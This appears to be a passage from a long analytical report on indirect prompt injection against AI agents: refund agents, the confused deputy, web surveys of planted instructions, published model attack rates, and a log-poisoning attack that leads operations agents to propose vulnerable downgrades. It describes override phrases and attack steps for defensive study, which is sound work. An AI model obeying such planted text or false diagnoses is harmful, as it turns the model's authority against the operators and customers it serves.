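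Even a correct label may be incomplete. It can show that a sentence came from the policy folder, but not that an employee pasted it there from a customer's email. If the shop had recorded each policy's author, scope and expiry date, the software could have dropped the Christmas rule in January without relying on the model's judgment. The third premise is therefore true of many current systems, but companies can make it less true with ordinary record-keeping. A forged receipt would still get through, because a label showing that the customer supplied it doesn't show whether the date is right.

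### Inferring authority from context

Another objection to this conclusion is that a capable model can work out who is entitled to give orders. If a customer's letter contained a line telling refund systems to approve the claim, a human clerk would not obey it, because the clerk knows without any label that customers don't write the shop's rules. The low success rates of attacks on Claude Opus 5 suggest that some models can now make similar distinctions much of the time.

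However, the clerk and the model both rely on clues in the text, and an attacker can write those clues. The successful text in the bunq test resembled ordinary transaction data. A customer who had seen the shop's policy could imitate its headings and the manager's style. A careful clerk who had doubts would phone the manager. An agent could similarly look up the rule in a register that customers cannot edit, but the protection would then come from the register rather than from the model's reading of the text.

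Greater capability does not always help either. Wen and colleagues report that as models have become better at reasoning and following instructions, they have also become more susceptible to injection. The results for Opus 5 suggest the opposite, so the effect probably depends on a model's training as well as its capability. Some of the necessary facts are also missing from the context. If the Christmas file has no date, even the most careful reading will not reveal that the offer ended in January.

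The conclusion therefore stands, but it leaves the rate open. "Sometimes" could mean one case in five or one in a million, and only tests on actual systems can narrow that down. A shop might accept £180 mistakes at a rate that would be intolerable for an agent with access to a production database.

### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of failure, the "confused deputy", long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there could run a compiler, a program that turns a programmer's code into a form the machine can run, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in a system directory because it stored usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records.

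A user told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file. He had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the compiler to overwrite the billing records.

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority is able to use. The compiler held some permissions for the company and others for the user, and its request didn't show which it was using. The refund agent is similar. It can send the shop's money, which the customer cannot do directly, and the payment system receives only a valid request from the agent.

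The idea applies to the hidden line and arguably to the forged receipt, since both let a customer use the agent's authority. It does not apply to the expired Christmas rule, because the manager who wrote it had the authority to set refund periods.

Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy. They can require the user to supply a permission with the file name and have the compiler use that permission when it writes the debugging output, so that an attempt to write to the billing file fails. This works because the file name is a separate value and engineers know it belongs to the user. In a language model, a customer's letter can influence every part of the output, including which tool the model calls and what amount it enters, so engineers have no separate value to which they could attach the customer's permissions.

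For this reason, David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies. He advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and to consider whether a language model is suitable at all if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it processes. After reading a customer's letter, the refund agent could then only ask for a refund, as a customer can, and someone else would have to grant it. The rule is safe because it stops the agent from granting refunds, but that was the job the shop wanted to automate.

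### The comparison with SQL injection

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types part of a command into a field meant for data, such as a box for an order number. If the website's code adds that text directly to a command of its own, the database may run both. The attacker can then read or change the whole database.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection in both the basic mistake and its consequences. In both cases, a developer combines trusted commands with a stranger's text, and the system acts on that text as a command. A visitor with no database account can then use a website's access to the database, just as a customer can use an agent's access to a shop's money.

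Prompt injection cannot be prevented in the same way as SQL injection. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's input to the database separately. A language model has no equivalent step. Filters are a poor substitute, and David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

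Developers of agents face a further problem that database programmers do not. A website can prevent order numbers from ever acting as commands without losing anything useful, but an agent sometimes should follow instructions in documents, such as the refund policy. Even if a model had a perfect barrier between instructions and data, the shop would still have to decide which files to treat as instructions. Designs that keep the two apart can narrow the problem, but only after people have made those decisions.

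Databases have no advantage over language models when the evidence is false, because a parameterised query stores a false delivery date just as it stores a true one.

According to David C, people first described SQL injection in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites. A decade of breaches led to better defaults, and the flaw is now rare on websites. He fears that organisations will repeat the pattern by adding language models to most of their applications before they have designed for prompt injection. Unlike SQL injection, prompt injection may have no complete fix.

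### Hard cases

Suppose a clerk at the refund desk tells the agent to do what an email says. The email asks for a refund on a particular order and, further down, for a copy of the customer list. The clerk has given the email's writer some of her authority, so an agent that rejected every instruction in retrieved content would wrongly refuse the refund. But that authority covers only actions that she could reasonably have meant to authorize and was entitled to take herself. Sending the customer list is not one of them, so the request for it is an injection even though she told the agent to follow the email.

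If she had read the email, the agent can reasonably treat the refund as her own request, but if she hadn't, she has authorized whatever its author asked for. The agent can't tell which from her words, so before doing anything costly it should show her the specific action and ask her to confirm it.

In another case, a headphone maker asks shops, in its warranty leaflet, to record the serial number of each returned item. The manufacturer has no right to direct the shop's agent, but the agent should probably comply, because the clerk wants the warranty claim to succeed and the leaflet contains information on how to make one. Wen and colleagues note that automatic detectors may flag harmless third-party requests as malicious.

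A supplier's request to use a new bank account needs an independent check, even if it is polite and gives a plausible reason. It reads much like a request for a serial number, and real suppliers do change banks, but a false account number can cost the full amount of every later invoice. An agent can follow the serial number request based on the document alone, because a needless serial number wastes only a few seconds.

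The definitions are hardest to apply when a service provider uses its own product information to influence an agent. For example, the refund agent might get return-shipping options from a courier's tool. Along with its prices, the courier might send instructions to favour its express service and link it to whatever the customer seems to need.

In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of provider-side injection. The provider in their test could write only text associated with its own product. It could not change facts about any product, see the user's private information or give the agent new permissions. Its text told the agent to keep the product in view, relate it to the user's circumstances and offer help with the next step, such as a setup checklist. The agent supplied the personal details itself, from information it was allowed to use.

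GPT-5 acted as the assistant, choosing among three options in each task. Six language models, including GPT-5, took turns playing the users. The provider's product always met the user's core requirements, but in a third of the tests it was worse on quality and cost. Compared with neutral text, the provider's directions raised the share of simulated users who chose the product by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three test environments. The experiment did not include real customers, who might be harder or easier to persuade.

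This counts as indirect prompt injection because the text contains directions and the provider has no right to direct the user's agent. This is true even if every fact in the recommendation is correct and the user makes the final choice. A check for false statements or forbidden tools would not detect it.

If the courier removed the instructions and sent only true, flattering facts about its express service, the agent's advice might be just as one-sided. It would not be a manipulated output as defined here, because the text would contain no embedded instruction or false evidence. The shop could reduce the influence of such text by accepting only a price, a delivery time and a few other fixed fields from each courier, but it would lose details that some customers would want.

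## How often planted instructions occur and how often models obey them

Calling prompt injection common could mean that many web pages contain planted instructions or that models often obey the ones they read. These are separate factors in the expected-loss expression, and researchers measure them differently. Surveys count planted text without showing whether any model obeyed it. To measure obedience, developers give a model planted text and count how often it complies. These tests don't measure how often the model would encounter such text in ordinary work.

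### A count across 1.2 billion web addresses

The fullest public count comes from Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, mostly variants of an order to disregard earlier instructions. Because the same phrases appear in tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, two reviewers sorted the 27,860 matches. They confirmed 12,075 as real instructions to an AI system, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

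That is about eight pages per million. The researchers added 3,312 more instances from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The larger totals help describe planted text, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is, because the researchers included pages from Censys and Shodan only if they already matched a phrase.

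The instructions are repetitive. Just 54 templates account for 95% of them, and the most common, found on 2,722 pages, orders the model to drop its instructions and return random numbers. Their apparent aims vary more, and one instruction can have several:

| Apparent aim | Instances | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Return random numbers |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | Do not train on this content |
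| Detect bots | 3,096 | Include a certain word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do another |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | Write only a positive review |
| Extract secrets | 13 | Reveal the system prompt |

Khodayari and colleagues class data protection and bot detection as defensive and disruption as offensive, although a site owner who feeds random numbers to a scraper may also be defending their content. Only 157 instructions were meant to make the system run a command, such as one that deletes database tables, and 48 promoted a job candidate.

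In the Common Crawl data, site operators wrote 81% of the instructions. Another 18% were in material that platforms host for others, such as job advertisements, and fewer than 2% were in comments and other user posts. So planted text on the open web rarely resembles the bunq test, in which an outsider put instructions into someone else's system.

About 70% of the instructions were in parts of a page that browsers do not display, such as code comments, metadata and HTTP headers, which are fields that a server sends ahead of the page. The share rises to about 87% with text hidden in other ways, such as by matching its colour to the background. Among pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained planted text at that time.

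### What a keyword search misses

Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. Their search could miss instructions in other languages, in images or in unfamiliar wording. Common Crawl also covers few pages behind a login, and a site can show planted text only to AI agents while sending its crawler a clean page.

The search method also affects which kinds of planted text are found. The researchers found that 99% of the instructions were meant to replace the model's task outright, and they suggest that defenders look for such overrides first. But a search for phrases about ignoring instructions will mostly find overrides. It would have missed the successful message in the bunq test, which contained none of those phrases. It would also miss false evidence, such as a forged account number on a web page, because it looks like any other account number.

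### Trials with real planted text

To test whether models obey such instructions, Khodayari and colleagues randomly selected 100 distinct instructions, along with a page containing each one. They asked 13 models to summarise each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials, and inspected every reply by hand.

| Format of the page | Model followed the instruction | Model failed with an error |
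|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the page's code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page's visible structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML, the code behind the page | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response, including HTTP headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small open-source models complied most often, in 8.0% of plain-text trials, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference between formats to clues in the HTML that a sentence is invisible to readers or sits in a comment. Plain text removes those clues, so the sentence looks like part of the article.

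They also warn that the low rates for HTML and raw responses partly reflect errors, because some pages were too long for some models. These errors explain only a little of the gap, since excluding the failed runs would raise the HTML rate from 1.1% to about 1.4%. The plain-text rate may also be too low, because removing a page's code usually removes its headers and comments, so some of the instructions may never have reached the models in that format.

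Closed-source models pointed out the planted text in about a quarter of their trials, and small models did so in about one in twenty. In six trials, a model identified the instruction as an attack and followed it anyway.

The trials tested only summarization, and the models had no tools. A model that returned random numbers counted as having complied, although that does its user very little harm. Models might obey an order to send money less often than an order to write a poem, or they might be easier to steer over a long task with many documents. Khodayari and colleagues say that the rates for complete agents could be higher or lower.

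Multiplying the two findings gives a rough estimate of how often models obey planted instructions. If eight pages in a million contain planted text and a model obeys it 3.9% of the time, the model will obey about one planted instruction for every three million pages it reads. An agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would obey one about every nine years, and the result would probably be nonsense. A search service that read 100 million pages a day would obey about 31 a day.

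But agents do not read pages at random. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that the security company Zscaler found two campaigns, including a payment scam, whose operators first raised their sites' search rankings. An attacker can also reach an agent without a web page, by emailing a forged invoice to a payables office that uses one.

### What three companies found on live websites

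Google also searched Common Crawl for common injection phrases. Its Gemini model then classified the matches, and people reviewed the results. Google describes the kinds of injections it found but gives no totals. They included pranks, advice on how to summarise a page, attempts to promote a business, and traps for unwanted bots. A small number aimed to steal data, and some sites had commands to delete the files on a user's machine. Google considered the deletion command it examined unlikely to succeed, and concluded that most authors seemed to be individuals running experiments or pranks.

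Google repeated the search on several editions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This is hard to interpret without the underlying number, because it could be a rise from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600.

Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, used data from the company's own monitoring of the web. Its report describes 12 cases in detail, including pages written to make an agent buy running shoes, make a donation or send $5,000 through PayPal. Of all the instructions Unit 42 detected, 28.6% were meant to produce irrelevant output and 14.2% to destroy data, but the report does not give the counts behind these percentages.

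Unit 42 rates the severity of a planted instruction by its writer's intent, so a hidden comment telling an AI system to delete its database counts as critical even if no system that reads the page could do so. The most common placement in Unit 42's data was visible text, at 37.8%, whereas Khodayari and colleagues found that most planted text was hidden. The two teams were probably looking at different sets of pages, so neither set of percentages should be taken as representative of the web. Unit 42's most elaborate case was a scam page written to pass automated advertisement review, but the team knew of no confirmed success against a review system in use.

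*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani at the security company Forcepoint, describes ten instructions that the company found on live sites by searching for four trigger phrases. They include the same $5,000 PayPal request, on a site that Unit 42 also lists, so adding the surveys together would count some text twice.

Sewani concludes that attackers are actively using indirect injection, and that shared wording across sites suggests organised tooling. His ten cases support a weaker conclusion, because he reports no victim and no agent that obeyed the instructions. Khodayari and colleagues found far more reuse of wording and said that it does not show coordination. People can copy a phrase they have seen elsewhere.

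Researchers can also classify the same instruction differently. One of Sewani's ten examples is a hidden notice that says the copyright owner forbids AI systems to answer questions about the page and tells them to write a poem about corn instead. Sewani classes it as a denial-of-service attack, but Khodayari and colleagues would probably have counted it as a site owner protecting content.

Gibney planted hidden text in emails and passed them to a summariser with no safeguards in a Forcepoint laboratory test, described in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*. The attack succeeded, which confirms that this route works against an unprotected system. The test does not show how many systems in use are unprotected.

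### The rates that developers publish

AI companies report the results of injection tests in system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models. A rate from these tests means little without the number of attempts, the setting and the safeguards (extra filters or monitors around the model).

The Claude Opus 5 rates of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen attempts come from a test that Anthropic developed with the security company Gray Swan and government institutes in the UK and the US. According to TechFeed, the test uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios that cover coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen.

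The environment in which a model operates can matter more than the choice of model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

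A different test can also change the result. VentureBeat reports that single attempts against the later Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded 7.03% of the time, or 2.09% with safeguards. Anthropic had tested it with Gray Swan's Shade, a tool that adapts its attacks to the model, so the newer model was probably not worse at coding securely than Opus 4.6.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI published on October 7. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, so it failed 2.87% of the indirect tests. That failure rate cannot be compared with Anthropic's 2.0% unless OpenAI also allowed fifteen attempts.

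Gray Swan now publishes its own comparison, which avoids some of these problems because one company runs the same test on every model. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and that Anthropic's models were close behind. Two models that others can download and run did much worse. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3% of the time, and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a 64.7% failure rate for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

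| Model | Setting | Safeguards | Attempts | Attack success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding | None | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer screen | None | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer screen | On | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | None | 1 | 7.03% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | On | 1 | 2.09% | VentureBeat |
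| Claude Opus 5 | Coding, tools and computer screen | Not given | 15 | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | Not given | Not given | 2.87% | Cross |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's comparison | Not given | 15 | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's comparison | Not given | 15 | 94.3% | iAfrica |

If models obey planted instructions less often on a test, the models may have improved or the test may have become too easy. Anthropic replaced an older test with its current one. According to TechFeed, Claude models had almost reached the top score on the older test. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models also score near the maximum on the commonly used tests. OpenAI responded by training a model, also called GPT-Red, to find new attacks.

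Companies that sell harder tests say these tests find more weaknesses. The security vendor PromptArmor built its test, *FrontierBreach*, around long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor claims that the test has the highest attack success rates against leading models from every provider. It also claims that this is the only known test in which any attack has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gray Swan's comparison reports a 2.5% attack success rate for that model.

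### One attempt and many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *p* is 1%, a single attempt fails 99% of the time. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. An attacker would need 69 attempts for a roughly even chance of succeeding at least once.

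A 1% success rate for planted instructions is realistic. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that rate from an Anthropic test in which the attacker adapted and combined several known techniques, and describes it as still a meaningful risk.

Actual attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for that model of 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Independent attempts would have given 38% for ten and more than 99% for a hundred. (That the observed rate for a hundred is also 63% is a coincidence.)

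Some scenarios are easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, an average success rate of 1% could mean that every attack works in one scenario out of a hundred and none works in the other 99, so a hundred attempts per scenario would still break only 1% of them. For an attacker who learns nothing from failure, the average chance of success across scenarios after a hundred attempts therefore lies between 1% and the 63% given by the formula.

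An attacker who learns from earlier attempts can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because the fiftieth attempt may be much stronger than the first. How much the attacker learns depends on feedback. In a test, the attacker usually sees how the model responded, while someone who emails invoices to a firm may learn only that no money arrived. That person could, however, buy the same accounting product, practise on it in private, and send the firm only the version that worked. The firm would then see one attempt, and its single-attempt rate would badly understate the risk.

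### Whether the danger is largely hypothetical

Some of this evidence suggests that the danger is still mostly hypothetical. Khodayari and colleagues found 13 attempts to extract secrets among 1.2 billion web addresses and the two additional sources. Google found mainly pranks and experiments. None of the surveys identified a victim, and the best models now resist nearly all the attacks in developers' tests. Khodayari and colleagues say that planted instructions on web pages are not yet a dominant threat but are widespread enough to deserve attention.

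The lack of observed victims is weak evidence that attacks rarely succeed. The surveys examined web pages, not the agents that read them, so they would have recorded no successful attacks however many occurred. Unit 42's statement that it knew of no confirmed success is slightly stronger evidence, because the team also investigates security incidents for customers, but the statement covered only systems that review advertisements.

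Low rates can also produce many successes when an attacker can make many attempts. If someone emails a planted instruction to 10,000 firms whose agents comply 0.2% of the time, about 20 agents will comply, though the firms' other checks might stop some or all of the resulting actions. Developers do not claim to have solved the problem. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it is not a problem a company solves and then moves on from, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI has admitted it may never be fully solved.

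However, this argument depends on the share of a firm's own invoices, tickets or applications that contain planted text, and nobody has published that figure. Developers' tests include an attack every time, so multiplying their rates by a firm's total workload would greatly overstate its losses. A firm cannot take the figure from the web surveys either, because an inbox that accepts messages from anyone attracts different people from a blog.

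For an agent that only summarises public web pages, the first view is probably right at present, because the planted text it will encounter is mostly crude and obeying it usually spoils a summary. That view is a poor guide for an agent that can pay suppliers. A single successful attack could do more harm than years of spoiled summaries, and an attacker has a reason to write something better than an instruction to return random numbers.

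Losses may also have happened without anyone reporting them. According to Cross, IBM puts the average cost of a breach caused by prompt injection at $5.89 million. If that is right, some organisations have already suffered serious harm, but the average does not show how many. Other victims may not know the cause. A firm that paid a forged invoice would probably record it as ordinary invoice fraud, and an employer that interviewed the wrong applicant might record nothing. To identify an injection, someone would have to keep the exact text the model received and examine it after the loss.

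## Configuration changes

A wrong setting made by a model takes effect without anyone having to act on it, whereas a wrong answer does harm only if someone relies on it. The setting then stays in place until someone finds it and changes it back. Agents that manage servers often decide what to change by reading logs, and an outsider can put text into a website's logs by using the site.

### Why a wrong setting can do more harm than a wrong answer

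Suppose the online shop from the refund example has a second agent that maintains its servers. If an engineer asks which database version the shop runs and the agent answers wrongly, the engineer can look it up and the mistake has no further effect. If the agent installs an outdated version, that version stays in place through every restart and affects everything that depends on the database, including the product pages, the checkout and the refund agent.

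Even minor mistakes in BGP settings can spread from network to network and have system-wide effects, according to earlier research cited in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents for network and IT operations. BGP is the protocol that networks use to tell each other which internet addresses they can reach.

A change can also do damage on the way to a correct result. If the agent moves the shop's database behind a new firewall but switches off the old one first, anyone can reach the database in the minutes between. Bilal and colleagues express the requirement as a condition on every moment of the change:

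*I*(*x*<sub>*t*</sub>) = 1 for every *t* from 0 to *T*

Here *x*<sub>*t*</sub> is the state of the network at time *t*, and *I* equals 1 when the network has all the properties its operators require, such as blocking unauthorized access to the database. A test of the finished configuration checks these properties only at the final time, *T*.

Like an open firewall port, an outdated database can go unnoticed, because it answers queries as well as a current one. If the old version has a publicly known flaw, an attacker can return weeks later and use that flaw to break in.

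### From a failed web request to a harmful repair

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues showed in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (2026) that an outsider can bring about such a change without gaining access to the system. They studied agents that diagnose faults from telemetry, the data a computer system records about itself. Telemetry consists of logs of events such as failed logins, metrics such as memory use, and traces that follow a request from one service to the next. Some of these agents repair the fault themselves, and others recommend a repair to an engineer.

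Outsiders cannot write to a company's logs directly. But when a request fails, an application usually records the input that caused the failure, because engineers need it to find bugs. The attack takes advantage of this:

1. The attacker examines the public parts of a website to learn what software it runs, then chooses a harmful change that could pass for a repair.
2. The attacker sends requests that are bound to fail, such as a request to follow a user who doesn't exist. In place of the user's name is the attacker's text, which the application copies into its log.
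3. The failed requests pile up and set off an alert, which starts the agent.
4. The agent reads the telemetry, finds the planted explanation and accepts it as the cause of the errors.
5. The agent makes the change or recommends it. Once the change is in place, the attacker uses the weakness it created.

The planted text contains a false cause for the errors and a matching remedy. In one of the researchers' examples, the false cause is a compatibility problem and the remedy is to go back to an old version of MySQL that has a publicly documented vulnerability. The attacker doesn't need to know which model the company uses, or whether a person reviews the agent's proposals.

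Pasquini and colleagues traced one run of a GPT-4o-based agent on a test social network. The agent first looked at network and memory figures, which contained nothing from the attacker. In its fifth action, it opened the web server's logs, which contained the planted text. It then reported that the web server was out of date and recommended upgrading it from a software source the attacker had named.

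The agent also looked up the exact version of the web server, which the planted text did not contain, and added it to the recommendation. An engineer reviewing the recommendation would have found the version correct, which makes the false diagnosis easier to believe.

### Success rates on two older models

For the main experiment, the researchers used three test applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful changes. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 trials. One change added the attacker's own software source to the server, another returned a service to a version with known flaws, and the third weakened a security setting, for example by switching internal checks to an unencrypted connection.

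The attack succeeded in about 90% of trials:

| Trials grouped by | Setting | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Social network | 97% |
| | Online shop | 92% |
| | Hotel booking | 82% |
| Model | GPT-4o | 96% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 84% |
| Harmful change | Return to a vulnerable version | 93% |
| | Add the attacker's software source | 88% |
| | Weaken a setting | 88% |

An attack counted as successful when the agent proposed the repair the attacker wanted. The 90% is therefore a rate of bad proposals, some of which an engineer could still have rejected. A separate model judged whether the two repairs matched, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgements they checked by hand.

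The hotel application was the hardest to attack because outsiders' text reached its telemetry only as part of web addresses, which replace spaces and punctuation with codes. In the online shop, the attack tool left only about five or six planted entries for every 100 requests it sent, but it succeeded 92% of the time. Many requests can fail without stopping an attack if the agent has to read only one planted entry.

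The attack also worked without the alert. The researchers tested agents that inspect the system on a schedule, using the model and agent design that had best resisted the attack. The attack succeeded in 11 of 15 trials.

The tested versions of the two models date from August 2024 and April 2025. The newer one resisted more often, so current models may do better. However, the low attack success rates that developers report for 2026 models come mainly from tests of planted instructions, and a model trained to reject those may still accept a planted explanation of why a server failed.

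### Why injection filters miss a false diagnosis

The planted log entry works mainly as false evidence, like the forged courier receipt at the refund desk. Its suggested repair can be worded as an instruction, but the agent can be misled without treating it as an order, because the operator has asked it to find a cause and a repair and the entry supplies both.

A comparison in the same study supports this reading. The researchers replaced the false cause with ten common injection phrases, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, and attached a harmful repair to each. They ran each version three times on the social network with GPT-4o, the setting where their own attack had worked best, and none of the runs succeeded. The agent identified the text as malicious in just over half of the runs and ignored it in most of the others.

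No version contained the repair without either a false cause or an injection phrase. The comparison therefore can't separate how much the false cause increased the agent's compliance from how much the familiar injection phrases reduced it.

Filters did little better than the agents. Pasquini and colleagues ran three filters on every line the agent received. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the planted entries, and DataSentinel, an academic detector, flagged 15%. None raised a false alarm on clean text, so their makers might be able to make them stricter.

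Stricter settings would not make it easier to tell planted instructions from genuine advice. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats commanding language in a tool's output as a strong sign of planted text, because tools are supposed to return data. That rule suits an order to ignore previous instructions, but genuine error messages also tell people to upgrade a program or change a setting. A filter that removed all such advice would deprive the agent of useful hints.

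Zhang and colleagues also recommend checking whether each field has the expected type and length. This seems more promising for logs, since a 25-word user name is suspicious even if the wording is innocent. An attacker could use shorter text, but would have less room for a convincing explanation.

Bilal and colleagues propose another check, which is to measure how far the different kinds of telemetry (metrics, traces and logs) disagree and reduce the agent's freedom to act when the disagreement passes a set limit. They acknowledge that signals can agree and still be wrong. This can happen in the log attack because the attacker's failed requests are real, so the metrics and logs correctly record the rise in errors and which requests failed, even though the explanation is false.

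The agent would have to test the explanation itself. The failed requests were for pages and users that had never existed, so changing the database version would not make them succeed.

### Removing outsiders' text from the logs

Pasquini and colleagues' own defence, AIOpsShield, edits the logs before the agent reads them. It replaces everything that outsiders could have written, without trying to recognise which text is malicious.

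Before the agent goes into service, a program sends the application the same kinds of failing requests that the attack uses, with a harmless marker in place of the planted text. It then searches the telemetry for the marker to find which fields outsiders can fill. A language model writes a pattern for each kind of entry, and software tests whether the pattern finds the right field. The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 patterns.

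When the agent later asks for logs, the software replaces the text in those fields with a neutral label. If someone fails to log in with a false diagnosis as the username, the agent sees a failed login by User#12. The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user failed to log in 50 times.

With this defence in place, none of the original attacks succeeded. The researchers did not report a new attack designed to defeat it. That would normally be a serious gap, because adaptive attackers have often broken published defences. It matters less here because rewording the text doesn't help an attacker if the agent never sees it. The attacker would need to find a field that the setup had missed, usually without access to the source code, which the company can examine.

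The defence could still fail where log entries have no regular structure for a pattern to match. It also covers only the text that users send to the application, so an attacker who can alter one of the agent's tools can bypass it.

Removing text could also make the agent worse at its job. To test this, the researchers gave an agent 12 ordinary diagnosis and repair tasks, three times each, with no attack. It completed 18 of 36 runs without the defence and 17 with it. But all 12 tasks involved either a wrong network port or a missing database user, and neither fault depends on what a customer types. If an unusual character in a customer's name crashed the checkout, the agent would see only a label in place of the text that caused the crash. Engineers could still find the cause in the original logs, which remain unchanged.

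Investigators need those originals too. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a diagnosis system that works in four logged stages, so that engineers can find the stage that failed and rerun the work from there. Keeping the full text of every log an agent reads is expensive, so the paper recommends storing identifiers and hashes (short fingerprints of a text) with pointers to the originals. If the company has deleted the originals by the time someone discovers the vulnerable database, investigators won't be able to tell from a hash why the agent chose it.

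### The autonomy ladder

The harm from a false diagnosis depends on what the agent may do with it. Bilal and colleagues describe four levels of authority, which they call an autonomy ladder. They define each level *k* by three things:

*A*<sub>*k*</sub> = (*T*<sub>*k*</sub><sup>read</sup>, *T*<sub>*k*</sub><sup>write</sup>, *G*<sub>*k*</sub>)

The first set contains the tools that only look things up, the second contains the tools that can change something, and *G*<sub>*k*</sub> contains the checks, or gates, that the agent cannot bypass. The definition does not mention the model, so a company can move the same model up the ladder by giving it another tool.

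The survey draws on 185 sources, but only 13 of them describe a language-model system doing operational work:

| Level | What the agent may do | Systems in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only copilot | Search, summarise and suggest queries | 1 |
| Analyst | Run queries and diagnose faults | 7 |
| Write-limited planner | Draft changes and carry out a few approved kinds | 5 |
| Closed-loop controller | Detect, repair and verify continuously within narrow limits | 0 |

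There is less evidence about agents with more authority. Researchers evaluated six of the eight read-only systems in connection with real production work. Of the five systems that could write, they evaluated four only in controlled settings such as testbeds. None of the 13 evaluations covered the full sequence of proposing a change, verifying it independently, carrying it out and reversing it. Bilal and colleagues also found only one direct test of manipulated telemetry in an operational agent, the log attack by Pasquini and colleagues.

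Thirteen systems are too few to estimate how common any safeguard is, and companies may run more capable agents without publishing anything about them. A missing test also doesn't mean that a system would fail it. But a company that wants an agent to work without supervision when changing its network can't cite published evidence that such an agent would recover from its own mistakes.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a cloud engineering system that is a partial exception to this shortage. The system restricts what the agent may do and how often it may retry. Every test run ended in either a verified deployment or a logged failure. This is useful, but a harmful change could still be deployed as verified if the verification did not look for the harm.

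The same difficulty affects the gate that Bilal and colleagues propose for network changes. A change Δ may go ahead only if it complies with policy, preserves the required properties and has a risk score below a set limit. They calculate the score as follows:

Risk(Δ) = *α* Blast(Δ) + *β* Novelty(Δ) + *γ* (1 − Coverage(Δ))

Blast is the estimated reach of the change, novelty is its distance from changes known to be safe, and coverage is how thoroughly the tests exercise the parts it alters. The operator sets the weights *α*, *β* and *γ*.

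If a company applied this gate to the shop's database, the planted downgrade could get a low score and pass, because it affects one service, engineers often return to an earlier version after a fault, and the usual tests would confirm that the old database works. A policy that prohibits versions with known vulnerabilities would stop it, but someone has to write that rule in advance and keep the list of versions up to date.

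### Detecting a bad change and reversing it

If a check before a configuration change misses a problem, a company may still be able to reverse the change, which is known as a rollback. Engineers often apply a change first to a small part of a system, called a canary, and software restores the old configuration if the canary shows signs of trouble.

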